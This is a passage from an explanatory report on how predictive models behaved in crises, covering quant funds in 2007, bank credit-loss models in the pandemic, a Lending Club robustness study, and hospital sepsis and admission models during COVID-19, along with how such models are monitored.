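A year later, in a second paper, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades to look for the start of the trouble. They ran a faster version of the rule, which bought the worst-performing tenth of shares over the previous five minutes and shorted the best-performing tenth. From its losses and those of other simulated portfolios, they inferred two *unwinds*, in which funds close their positions by selling what they own and buying back what they have shorted.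 The first lasted from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August. The second began when the market opened on Monday 6 August and lasted until about 1 p.m.

This moves the start of the crisis to a day when the daily rule had made money. The difference comes partly from the choice of shares. The second paper used only the 1,500 shares in a Standard & Poor's index, on which the daily rule lost 0.30% on the Monday.

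### How one sale spread

Under Khandani and Lo's hypothesis, a large fund or a bank's trading desk needed to raise cash or reduce its risk, perhaps because of losses on mortgages. It closed its share portfolio because mortgage securities were hard to sell at the time. Selling the shares it owned pushed their prices down, and buying back the shares it had shorted pushed their prices up. Every other fund with the same positions lost money on both sides. Some of these funds then hit loss limits set by themselves or their lenders and made the same trades, which moved prices further.

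The funds held similar positions because they used similar models. Khandani and Lo argue that funds applying similar methods to the same historical data will usually find the same regularities and make the same bets. Many funds also bought their risk software from the same few suppliers.

This mechanism hardly depends on the quality of the bets. Khandani and Lo imagine several large funds that all buy shares with odd identification numbers and short those with even ones. The strategy is worthless, but if one fund liquidates quickly, the others lose money just as they would with a good one.

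A second group of traders probably made things worse by withdrawing from the market. *Market makers* stand ready to buy from sellers and sell to buyers, and by 2007 hedge funds were doing much of this work with fast automated strategies. Unlike the exchanges' official market makers, these funds could stop whenever they liked. The five-minute rule, which imitates their business, lost an average of about 0.01% per trade on Monday and Tuesday and 0.19% on Wednesday. Khandani and Lo suspect that the early losses alerted the funds to a sale too large for them to absorb, and that many withdrew on Wednesday. Positions that the daily rule took in response to Wednesday's price moves had gained 8.2% after five trading days, so traders who could afford to stay did well.

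### Evidence from outside the funds

Khandani and Lo had no access to any fund's positions, trades or loans, and they call their conclusions tentative and speculative. In 2007 they wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened. By 2008 they doubted this, because the people involved may not have seen what other funds were doing.

Their best evidence for the unwind, apart from the rebound, is trading volume. They ranked shares on five measures that quantitative funds commonly use, such as a company's book value relative to its share price. If funds were closing portfolios built on these measures, the shares at the extremes of each ranking should have traded unusually often. The rankings explained more than 10% of the differences in trading volume between shares in early August, but had never explained as much as 5% before July. This fits an unwind well, though the volume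 data are not enough to identify who was selling or why.

It also leaves open whether anyone was forced to sell. Several managers may each have chosen to borrow less as a precaution, without realising how many others held the same shares, and the losses would have looked much the same.

A more serious alternative, that prices changed for good economic reasons, may explain some of July's slow decline but poorly explains the losses of 7 to 9 August. Shares that look cheap relative to book value often belong to troubled companies, which suffer when credit is scarce, so their decline in July could have been a sensible response to the mortgage crisis. But such a response should have lasted, and much of August's price change reversed within a day or two.

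### Why 1998 was a poor guide

The obvious earlier crisis to learn from began on 17 August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its government bonds. Over the following weeks, Long-Term Capital Management, a highly leveraged hedge fund that traded mainly bonds, came close to collapse. Other bond funds had to sell into falling markets, much as the share funds did in August 2007.

The contrarian rule was largely unaffected in August 1998. It gained 0.96% on the day of Russia's default and 1.04% on the day Long-Term Capital Management lost $550 million. Over the month it earned an average of 0.64% a day, slightly more than its average for the year. Its worst three-day loss in August and September 1998 was 2.0%. At 8:1 leverage, that loss would have been about 8%, compared with 27% in August 2007.

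Someone with data on both calm and stressed periods up to 2006 could therefore have concluded that the strategy was safe in a credit crisis, and perhaps that it deserved more leverage. This is an especially awkward case of a new crisis differing from the last, because the earlier crisis supported the wrong conclusion.

Khandani and Lo give three possible reasons for the difference between 1998 and 2007, and think all of them may be partly right. In 1998, fewer firms traded both bonds and market-neutral share portfolios, so losses on one were less likely to cause sales of the other. Less money was invested in these share strategies, and the funds probably used less leverage. The strategy's success then attracted more money, which later made it dangerous. A history of share prices would not have shown any of these changes.

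### Learning or liquidity

A quantitative fund forecasts which shares will do better and estimates how much it could lose, and it uses the loss estimate to decide how much to borrow. The forecasts mostly continued to work through August 2007. The relation between one day's returns and the next day's changed direction for three days, which counts as concept shift, but it then changed back, and the contrarian rule's profits continued roughly along their earlier trend.

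Quick retraining, which may have helped Instacart, would have hurt these funds. A fund that refitted its model to those three days would have learned to buy recent winners and short recent losers. On Friday it would have lost about 6% at 2:1 leverage, or 24% at 8:1.

The risk estimates failed. David Viniar, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Khandani and Lo reply that such improbable events should practically never happen, and conclude that either extreme returns are far more common than a normal distribution implies, or the standard deviation changes over time and occasionally jumps. They think contrarian trading may have contributed to the problem, because the funds damped price movements by buying what others sold, and the low volatility then seemed to justify more borrowing.

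The problems with the forecasting models came mainly from poor liquidity and crowding, while the problems with the risk models came from a failure of learning. More data of the usual kind would probably not have fixed the risk models, because a fund needed to know how much borrowed money stood behind positions like its own, and its competitors kept that secret.

Watching market volatility would not have helped the funds much. The VIX, an index of the volatility that investors expect in the American share market, fell slightly on Tuesday 7 and Wednesday 8 August and jumped only on Thursday 9 August. A regime-based portfolio that waited for the jump would have sold just before the rebound. Measures of liquidity did give some warning. Khandani and Lo estimate that a $5,000 trade on 26 July moved prices as much as a trade of about $353,000 had on 2 July. The figure depends on their assumption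 about how price changes grow with trade size, and they calculated it after the crisis.

### Losses in 2025 and 2026

Quantitative funds have had several smaller episodes of this kind recently. The most detailed analysis is MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* (2025). Goldman Sachs estimated that quantitative equity funds lost 4.2% between June and late July 2025, while American shares rose by about 8% to record highs. Heavily shorted shares did especially well, and those that were also volatile rose by more than the sum of the two separate effects. A model that simply adds such effects together would therefore have underestimated the losses.

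MSCI also found that shares at the extremes of several common rankings moved together less as the summer went on. Crowded shares tend to move together because the same funds trade them, so the decline suggests that some funds were closing their positions. Like Khandani and Lo, MSCI had no data on what the funds held.

Losses in the summer of 2026 were faster. Lee (2026), using Goldman's figures, reported that systematic long-short funds lost 3.1% in five days, their worst such stretch since December 2023, and another 2.1% the following week. The S&P 500 rose steadily in that second week. The funds were still up 11.1% for the year.

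In October 2026 an index of market-neutral equity funds lost 2.48%, its worst October on record, compared with 0.87% for the S&P 500, according to Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn't Escape the AI Slump in October*. A different index of such funds had lost only 0.39% in August 2007. The two indexes may not cover comparable funds, but the contrast suggests that a monthly average can obscure large losses when prices rebound within the month.

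Crowding also occurs among human stock pickers. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) cites a Goldman finding about funds run by human stock pickers, systematic funds and funds that combine several strategies. There was no day from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic to the end of 2025 on which all three groups lost more than 0.8%, but there were three such days in 2026 by mid-October.

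These figures do not separate funds that use machine learning, or let language models choose their trades, from funds with simpler rules, so they do not show whether machine-learned strategies crowd more or less than others. Khandani and Lo's argument about similar methods and shared data gives a reason to expect some crowding, and funds that relied on the same language model would have one more thing in common. But a more flexible model might find regularities that competitors have missed. Researchers would need the funds' holdings, or at least their daily returns, to test whether machine-learned funds still lose money together once the effect of well-known strategies is removed.

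## Bank and consumer-credit models in the pandemic and in volatile markets

In 2020, many American lenders' models overestimated defaults, whereas the subprime models of 2007 had underestimated them. Unemployment rose from 4.4% in March to 14.7% in April, and models fitted to data from the Great Recession of 2007–09 predicted a surge in missed payments. Recorded missed payments fell instead, because lenders let people postpone what they owed and the government replaced much of their lost income.

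### What banks in Britain reported

In August 2020 the Bank of England asked banks and insurers how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning, and 32 firms replied. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports the results for the 26 banks, which held about 88% of British bank assets. It leaves out the six insurers because there were too few to represent their industry. Nine of the 26 banks, or about 35%, said the pandemic had hurt their models' performance.

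The survey did not ask which models had performed worse. It listed "model performance" among possible problems, alongside hiring and data supply, and banks could only describe the effect as large or small, positive or negative. It mentioned uses such as credit, fraud detection and customer service only in a question about investment plans. Bholat and colleagues think the likely causes were rising unemployment and postponed mortgage payments, which would point to credit models, but the banks did not report this themselves.

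They also say that banks had to recalibrate both their machine-learning and traditional models, but don't say how many did so or how well it worked. Half of the banks planned to expand their use of machine learning in customer service, where enquiries had risen sharply. Only 16% had increased the money or staff for existing applications, and a similar share had cut them. *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), a shorter Bank of England article on the same survey, called for more continuous monitoring in place of static testing.

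The 35% figure reflects banks' opinions of their models rather than measured error. In August 2020, only months into the pandemic, banks could not yet know how many of their recent borrowers would default. A bank that monitored its models closely may have reported a problem that a less careful bank had missed. The banks' own supervisors distributed the survey, which may have made some banks reluctant to admit failures. Some lending also involved no credit model, because the government fully guaranteed its Bounce Back Loans to businesses and lenders issued them without assessing the borrower's creditworthiness.

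### High unemployment, few recorded defaults

Dettling and Lambie-Hanson (2021) point out in *Why is the Default Rate So Low?* that missed mortgage payments in the US closely followed unemployment during the Great Recession. In the Federal Reserve data published with their study, mortgage delinquency rose from 3.5% in early 2006 to 9.4% in the third quarter of 2009, while unemployment rose from 4.7% to 9.6%. On a straight line through those two points, delinquency rises 1.2 percentage points for each point of unemployment. Extending the line to the 14.7% unemployment of April 2020 gives a predicted delinquency rate of about 15%.

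*Government and Private Household Debt Relief during COVID-19* (Cherry, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) uses state unemployment, local house prices, and the borrower's credit score and debts to estimate the chance that a mortgage is at least 30 days overdue. The model was fitted to data from 2006 to 2017, which included a severe recession. It predicted a delinquency rate of 6.85% for April 2020 and rates above 3% into 2021. The actual rate fell from 3% to 1.8%. Between April 2020 and May 2021, the predicted rate was on average 3 percentage points higher than the actual rate, which Cherry and colleagues translate into 1.5 to 2.5 million "missing defaults".

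Much of the gap comes from *forbearance*, an arrangement that lets a borrower skip or reduce payments for a time and make them up later. A March 2020 law gave homeowners with federally backed mortgages the right to up to a year of forbearance, and many other lenders offered it voluntarily. By May 2021, more than 70 million Americans had entered forbearance on at least one loan. Lenders could not report a loan as delinquent if the borrower had been up to date when forbearance began, so a household that had stopped paying could still appear up to date in the data. When Dettling and Lambie-Hanson counted borrowers who were delinquent or in forbearance, the total again closely followed unemployment.

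The model's error depends partly on what counts as a missed payment. For every 10 missing delinquencies, Cherry and colleagues found about 14 mortgage borrowers who skipped payments under forbearance. If those borrowers had counted as delinquent, the model would have predicted too few missed payments instead of too many. Some of the 14 would probably have kept paying if forbearance had not been available, since it let them skip payments without harming their credit scores.

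But banks' loss forecasts really were wrong, because the amounts that banks wrote off fell too. Losing a job had also become less likely to leave people unable to pay. Most unemployed workers received more in benefits than they had earned at work, whereas benefits replace about 40% of earnings in a typical recession. Dettling and Lambie-Hanson found less delinquency and forbearance where income support was more generous relative to local incomes, although this is only a correlation. The pandemic therefore brought both concept shift and a change in how lenders recorded the outcome.

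### Opposite errors in two recessions

*CECL Implementation and Model Risk in Uncertain Times* (Canals-Cerdá, 2024) tests the same kind of model on car loans in both recessions, using a 5% sample of American credit records from 2001 to 2022. It sorts the loans into eight risk groups and predicts how many in each will default within nine quarters, using each state's unemployment rate and the change in that rate over six months. The models were given the unemployment rates that actually occurred, so a poor economic forecast cannot explain their errors.

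A model trained on loans from 2001–05 did well in good years but predicted too few defaults in the Great Recession. A model trained on loans from 2001–17 did well on loans up to 2018, then predicted a sharp rise in defaults that did not happen. Canals-Cerdá and Kerr, in *Forecasting credit card portfolio losses in the Great Recession*, found that credit-card models fitted to data without a downturn severely underpredicted losses for some groups of borrowers.

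The opposite errors both arose from the limited range of conditions in the training data. Between 2001 and 2007, unemployment in most states stayed between 3% and 7%, so a model had little evidence of what a large rise would do. Adding data from the Great Recession corrected the first error but helped cause the second. In that recession, unemployment rose while house prices fell, and government relief came late. The weight a model gives to unemployment can include the effects of whatever usually accompanies it. In 2020, unemployment rose without most of those conditions and reached levels far outside the training data, with a peak of 28.5% in Nevada.

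The models' ranking of borrowers stayed more accurate than their predicted default rates. For each year's loans from 2001 to 2020, the eight risk groups had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.84, with the lowest values in 2006–09 and 2020. These values slightly overstate the ranking's accuracy, because Canals-Cerdá chose the groups using data from all of those years. A single new baseline would not have fully corrected the pandemic predictions, because the overprediction was proportionally largest for the safest borrowers.

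Either adding loans from 2018–20 to the training data or removing unemployment from the model trained on 2001–17 brought the predictions close to the actual default rates. Neither change would have been an obvious choice at the time. The nine-quarter outcomes of loans made in 2020 were not available until 2022 or later. A model without unemployment would have given little warning of the Great Recession, because its predictions change only with the mix of borrowers. To choose correctly between the models with and without unemployment, a bank would have needed to know in advance whether relief would arrive.

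In *Credit card loss forecasting*, Sengupta and Wheeler (2024) suggest a way to avoid that choice. They built models of the kind that large banks use, fitted them to credit-card accounts from 2008 to 2018 and applied them to 2019–21. Errors in the pandemic fell substantially when they added economic measures beyond the labour market and made the models respond to lasting changes rather than brief jumps. The models still fitted the Great Recession about as well as before. This suggests that a single model may be able to cover both kinds of period, but the researchers chose the changes after seeing what had gone wrong in 2020, so the next recession would be a fairer test.

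### What the errors cost and how banks responded

The overpredictions tied up money in reserves. In early 2020 the largest American banks had just adopted an accounting rule called CECL (current expected credit loss), which requires a bank to set aside reserves for the losses it expects over a loan's whole life. By the second quarter, these banks' reserves for car loans were about 2.7 times their 2019 level, compared with 1.6 times at banks still under the old rule. Part of the difference comes from the rule change, which raised total reserves by about 30% on the first day. Economic forecasts also contributed, since one-year-ahead unemployment forecasts were off by as much as 9 percentage points.

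Many banks used their judgement to adjust their models' results up or down. Some excluded pandemic data from training because the usual link between the economy and defaults no longer held. Others kept the new data and adjusted the results. Replacing a model quickly was difficult, since American banks take an average of 12 weeks to validate one of their most important models. Canals-Cerdá recommends keeping several simple models ready and watching individual risk groups for early signs of trouble.

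Breeden (2020), in *Adjusting loss forecasts for the impacts of government assistance and loan forbearance*, argues that the overpredictions were useful as an upper bound on what losses would have been without government help. Breeden heads a modelling firm, but the argument has some support, since delinquency and forbearance together followed unemployment. Still, nobody can check whether the predictions were an upper bound, and unemployment reached 14.7%, well beyond anything in the models' data.

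### Lending Club loans in calm and volatile markets

Unlike these studies, *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (Baviskar, 2025) trains one model for calm periods and another for stressed ones. It uses 2014 and 2015 loans from Lending Club, an American company that connected individual borrowers with investors. The study labels a loan calm if the VIX was below 15 and stressed if it was above 20, and discards those in between, leaving 166,027 calm loans and 100,976 stressed ones.

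Baviskar trained a separate model on each set with LightGBM, a program that adds together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. On 2,000 held-out loans from its own set, each model had an AUROC of 1.0000. Baviskar then made small, deliberate changes to the inputs, within a fixed limit, to push the predictions in the wrong direction. The AUROC fell to 0.9554 in the calm set and 0.9123 in the stressed set. The study divides the stressed model's fall by the calm model's to get a "risk amplification factor":

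**0.0877 ÷ 0.0446 = 1.97**

Baviskar concludes that economic stress nearly doubles the models' vulnerability to manipulation. Two other measures from the same experiment do not support this.

| Effect of the changed inputs | Calm | Stressed | Stressed ÷ calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC | 0.0446 | 0.0877 | 1.97 |
| Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | 40.45 | 38.15 | 0.94 |
| Rise in "expected loss" per loan | $333.91 | $320.05 | 0.96 |

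The stressed model did slightly better on accuracy and expected loss. After the changes, both models classified only about 60% of loans correctly, although predicting that everyone would repay would have been right about 82% of the time. Most of the new errors were false alarms. Expected loss is calculated from the model's own predicted probability of default and the size of the loan, not from a lender's actual losses, so the increase means only that the changed inputs raised the predicted risks.

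Baviskar also reports that the stressed model missed more defaults, but these figures cannot all be right. The reported miss rate is 2.9% of defaults when the model used the original inputs and flagged the riskiest 10% of calm-period loans. Since 17.4% of all the calm-period loans defaulted, the flagged loans could include at most 57% of the defaults, and the model must have missed at least 43%.

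### A perfect score on loan defaults

A bigger problem is the AUROC of 1.0000. Nobody can rank borrowers perfectly from a loan application, because some people lose their jobs or fall ill later. The most likely explanation is *leakage*, in which the inputs contain information about the outcome that a lender would not have had when deciding. Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) report in *PaMIR* that many public loan files include columns filled in after a default, such as the amount recovered from the borrower. Models trained on such columns score higher than any lender could when deciding on a loan.

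Lending Club's records also contain variables with information from after a loan was issued, which *The Challenger* (2025) excludes before fitting its models. Ordinary results on Lending Club data are far from perfect. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022), which used inputs such as the terms of the loan, concluded from its models' accuracy and AUROC that the task is "difficult with the features available".

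Baviskar attributes the perfect scores to the "high separability" of the inputs and treats the scores as a clean baseline. The study does not list those inputs, so leakage is strongly suspected but not proven. By contrast, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) lists all 21 inputs to its LightGBM model of Lending Club defaults. If Baviskar's inputs do include information from after the loan application, the risk amplification factor applies to a model that no lender could have used, and some of the changed columns did not yet exist when the borrower applied.

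The "stress" in this study was also mild. The share market had some turbulent weeks in 2014 and 2015, but there was no credit crisis, and the default rates in the two sets were close, at 17.4% and 18.2%. Lending Club's loans ran for three or five years, so if the VIX label refers to the date of issue, as seems likely, a borrower with a "stressed" loan may have made nearly all the payments in calm markets.

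Because Baviskar tested each model only on loans from its own regime, the study cannot show how well a calm-period model works under stress, or whether a model trained on stressed loans would do better. The stressed model also had about 40% fewer loans to train on, which could have made it more fragile regardless of market conditions. A more informative experiment would remove every column recorded after the loan was issued, cut the calm training set to the size of the stressed one, and test both models on loans from both regimes.

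## The Epic sepsis alert and other hospital models when COVID-19 arrived

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts from its sepsis model because nurses said there were too many. The number of alerts rose at hospitals using the model, but it is much less clear that the alerts became less accurate, so this may not be a case of a model failing in a crisis.

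### From a patient's record to an alert

*Sepsis* is a severe inflammatory response to an infection, in which organs begin to fail. One in three patients who die in hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, also occur in many other illnesses.

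More than half of American hospitals use records software from Epic Systems, which released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the model turns a patient's electronic record into a score from 0 to 100. The first version is a logistic regression, like the subprime default models, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Epic based it on more than 400,000 patient visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. One input is whether the patient has received antibiotics, even though a doctor who orders them usually suspects an infection already.

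The score is supposed to be the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis within six hours, according to Karandeep Singh, who headed the Michigan committee that oversees such models, in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Each hospital picks the score that triggers an alert. Michigan used 6, and many others used 5 or 6. A hospital with such a low threshold accepts many false alerts to miss fewer cases.

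Epic's sepsis model performed poorly even before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model triggered alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of patients with sepsis, and only about 12% of patients it flagged had the condition. Part of the gap in AUROC came from how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from when a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis.

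With so many false alerts, there is a risk of *alert fatigue*, in which staff start to ignore all alerts, including the correct ones.

### Fewer patients, more alerts

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, collected scores from the Epic sepsis model at four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. They aligned the hospitals by the date of the first COVID-19 case, applied a threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

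| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The main comparison is between the week beginning 21 days before the first case and the week beginning 21 days after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, mainly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, while daily alerts rose by 43%. At first the share of patients with an alert rose only because there were fewer patients. The number of alerts did not start to rise until the second week after the first case.

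Cancelled operations can explain only part of the change. Even if none of the 3,525 patients missing from the later count would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts spread over 6,634 patients would give a share of 14%, not 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than those they replaced, or whose scores were higher for some other reason.

The share of patients with an alert generally rose at larger hospitals, while the changes at smaller ones were mixed. Michigan's pause coincided with the rise in its alerts, which supports the nurses' account.

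### Accuracy and workload

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, present the Michigan episode as a malfunction. They call the alerts "spurious" and write that the pandemic "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis", which would be concept shift. Singh signed that letter and worked on the 24-hospital study. The study, published four months later, is more cautious. It mentions distribution shift as one possible cause of the extra alerts and states that the researchers did not evaluate the model's accuracy.

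A working model should produce more alerts when patients are sicker, and Wong and colleagues point out that more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave died or had to move to intensive care. COVID-19 is an infection that can make organs fail, so some of these patients had sepsis by the usual definition, which does not require bacteria. Whether the relation between inputs and outcome changed therefore depends on what the model is supposed to predict. A fever was probably a worse sign of bacterial sepsis in April 2020 than in 2015, but if the target includes sepsis caused by viruses, the relation may have stayed fairly similar.

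The alert counts fit either account. If 12% of alerts were correct before the pandemic, as at Michigan, then 953 daily alerts included about 114 correct ones and 839 false ones. The later total of 1,363 could have split in very different ways:

| Assumed share of correct alerts | Correct alerts per day | False alerts per day |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 82 | 1,281 |
| 12% | 164 | 1,199 |
| 30% | 409 | 954 |

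These splits are only illustrative, since the 12% figure is for hospital stays at one site, not daily alerts. But even in the last row, where alerts are correct more than twice as often as before, staff get about 115 more false alerts a day.

A hospital can have good reason to pause a model even if its accuracy has not changed. Nurses at Michigan described the number of alerts during the epidemic as untenable. Even a correct alert might not have helped them much, because hospitals had designed their responses to sepsis alerts mostly around bacterial infections, and antibiotics do not work against a virus. Staff on a ward full of COVID-19 patients also had little need for an alert to know that the patients were in danger.

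The pause probably did little harm. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis in the earlier validation at Michigan, the model had flagged only 183 whom doctors had not treated promptly. Michigan could have raised the threshold instead of pausing the alerts, but the model would then have missed more cases, and nobody yet had the outcome data needed to choose a new threshold. Nobody measured alert fatigue either, so the evidence for it is what the nurses said.

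### An emergency department in Southampton

Two other studies did measure the accuracy of models not refitted for the pandemic. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, studied a model for the emergency department of Southampton General Hospital in England. When a nurse first assesses how urgent a patient's case is, the model predicts whether the hospital will admit the patient or send them home. It uses boosted decision trees, as in Baviskar's loan study, and its inputs include age, the main complaint, past illnesses, how the patient arrived and any vital signs on record.

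The researchers trained the model on 40,309 visits from April 2019 onwards. They tested it on 37,367 later visits before the national lockdown of 23 March 2020 and on 4,726 visits between then and the end of April. The AUROC fell from 0.856 before lockdown to 0.826 after it. The drop is statistically significant but small, and it may be slightly understated because the "before" group includes the first weeks of March, when the epidemic was already changing who came to the hospital.

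At a threshold that still caught 75% of admissions, the extra errors were all false alarms about patients who went home. *Average precision*, which summarises how often positive predictions are correct across different thresholds, improved, but only because a larger share of visits now ended in admission.

Part of the fall in AUROC may have come from losing the easy cases. People with minor wounds largely stopped coming, and a model can easily rank someone with a cut finger below someone who arrives by ambulance and cannot breathe. With fewer such pairs to compare, the AUROC falls even if patients with the same inputs have the same true risk as before. Record-keeping also changed, because the hospital's system at first had no category for COVID-19 and staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult". Duckworth and colleagues could not separate these effects from concept shift.

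They also tried to detect the change by examining how the model reached its predictions, using *SHAP values*, which divide a single prediction among the inputs. The contribution of breathing rate, for example, is how much the prediction changes when breathing rate is added to the other available inputs, averaged over all the combinations of inputs that might already be available. Suppose the average predicted risk of admission is 30%. For one patient, arrival by ambulance adds 20 percentage points, age adds 15 and a normal breathing rate subtracts 5, which gives a prediction of 60%.

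To compare weeks with different admission rates, the researchers ignored whether each contribution was positive or negative and converted it into a share of the total. In the example, the total is 40 points and the shares are 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. They then tracked each input's average share from week to week. In March 2020, breathing rate and the way the patient arrived became more important, while the recorded complaint became less important.

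This method needs no outcome data, so a hospital could use it within days of a change. But it is not very specific. The importance of breathing rate had also peaked in December 2019, probably because of flu, although the model's AUROC was stable then. A hospital that retrained its model whenever this signal rose would have retrained it in December for no benefit.

Duckworth and colleagues also suggest using the shares to help identify concept shift. If a model's performance falls while the shares stay steady, concept shift is the likely cause, because the model is using its inputs as before but getting worse results. In Southampton, performance and the shares changed at the same time, so the test could not show whether concept shift was the cause.

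### Six models at two German hospitals

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* covers a longer period. The researchers built separate models for sepsis, delirium (sudden confusion) and acute kidney injury at a community hospital and at a specialist heart and diabetes centre. They trained the community hospital's models on data up to 2017 and the heart centre's on data from 2017 and 2018, then tested them on each later year up to 2021. None of the six had a statistically significant change in AUROC between any two years. The results for sepsis were:

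| Hospital and year | Stays with sepsis | Stays with an alert | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community hospital, 2018 | 1.67% | 11.86% | 0.963 |
| Community hospital, 2019 | 1.49% | 13.12% | 0.964 |
| Community hospital, 2020 | 1.24% | 14.65% | 0.955 |
| Community hospital, 2021 | 1.66% | 17.17% | 0.956 |
| Heart centre, 2019 | 3.70% | 12.82% | 0.974 |
| Heart centre, 2020 | 3.86% | 12.47% | 0.981 |
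| Heart centre, 2021 | 3.89% | 12.79% | 0.984 |

At the community hospital, the share of stays with a sepsis alert rose by 45% in three years. The number of alerts in the American hospitals rose by about as much in six weeks. The increase at the community hospital began in 2019, before the pandemic, although anyone who looked only at 2019 and 2020 might have attributed it to COVID-19. Delirium alerts followed the same pattern. The researchers think alerts probably increased because patients' records had become longer, which gave the models more observations that could trigger an alert.

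The stable AUROC also does not reflect the drop in the share of alerts that were correct. Even if the model had caught every case of sepsis, at most 14% of its alerts could have been correct in 2018 (1.67 ÷ 11.86) and 8.5% in 2020.

This is weaker evidence about crises than it may seem, because yearly averages mix the epidemic waves with quieter months and could hide a bad few weeks like those at Michigan. The researchers, several of whom worked for the health-software company Dedalus, also scored each patient at the end of the stay, when the record was complete. That is easier than warning staff in advance and probably helps explain the very high AUROCs. Still, neither this study nor the one from Southampton found a collapse in how well the models ranked patients by risk.

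### The second version of the sepsis model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses boosted trees instead of logistic regression, and a hospital can train it on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still had the original.

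Researchers compared the two versions of the Epic sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When they set the new version's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 to 37 across sites, so one hospital cannot simply copy another's.

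The model produced 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours, so staff would still have many alerts to deal with. Blocking repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the total but could not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

The new version did worse at Michigan and at Oregon Health & Science University, where the data came only from large specialist hospitals with very ill patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues found a similar pattern within one health system, Mass General Brigham, in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). They ran the model without showing its scores to staff. For sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They attribute the drop to nearly everyone in intensive care having abnormal readings and a high risk,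 which leaves less difference between patients for the model to detect. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the old version also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses.

This matters in an epidemic, when the patients on ordinary wards become more like those in intensive care. The model would probably rank patients less accurately then, even if everything it had learned about sepsis remained true. Local training may not prevent that. Dutta and colleagues trained their copy on patients from early 2023 and saw no decline between March and August 2024, but neither those months nor the test periods at the other four health systems included a shock like that of spring 2020.

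### Monitoring models in use

*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision-Making Workflows* lists four things a hospital can monitor: a model's inputs, its scores, the importance of each input, and patient outcomes. According to the paper, the first three are indirect measures and may miss a change that matters to patients, while the fourth requires reliable outcome data, which may not be available. American and European regulators encourage monitoring but do not specify how to detect a decline in performance.

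Patient outcomes can also mislead about a model's accuracy, because staff act on its alerts. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without help, and prompt treatment saves 25 of them. The records then show only 15 correct alerts, so the model looks much worse than it is, and the better staff respond, the worse it looks. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) call such treatments "confounding medical interventions" in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*.

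Staff reports are a useful addition because they don't require outcome data or a statistical test. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals make it easy for clinicians to report alerts that conflict with their judgement, and that a committee with the power to switch off a model follow up on those reports. Michigan had such a committee in 2020.

In a 2024 survey of American hospitals, 71% of respondents said they used predictive models built into their records software (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). Of those hospitals, 79% said they had evaluated or monitored at least some models after introducing them, and 58% said they had done so for all or most. Only about half of the hospitals that received the survey replied, and a "yes" could mean anything from a live dashboard to a single check.

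For *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), Owens, Griffen and Damaraju interviewed 21 specialists and found no well-established monitoring system, even at large teaching hospitals. One medical informatics chief said that about five years earlier nobody had monitored anything, and that the first improvement was an annual check. Most of the specialists could describe a model that had failed, but people had discovered nearly all of these failures by chance or through improvised checks. One specialist recalled a hospital laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

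## Hospital models retrained on pandemic data

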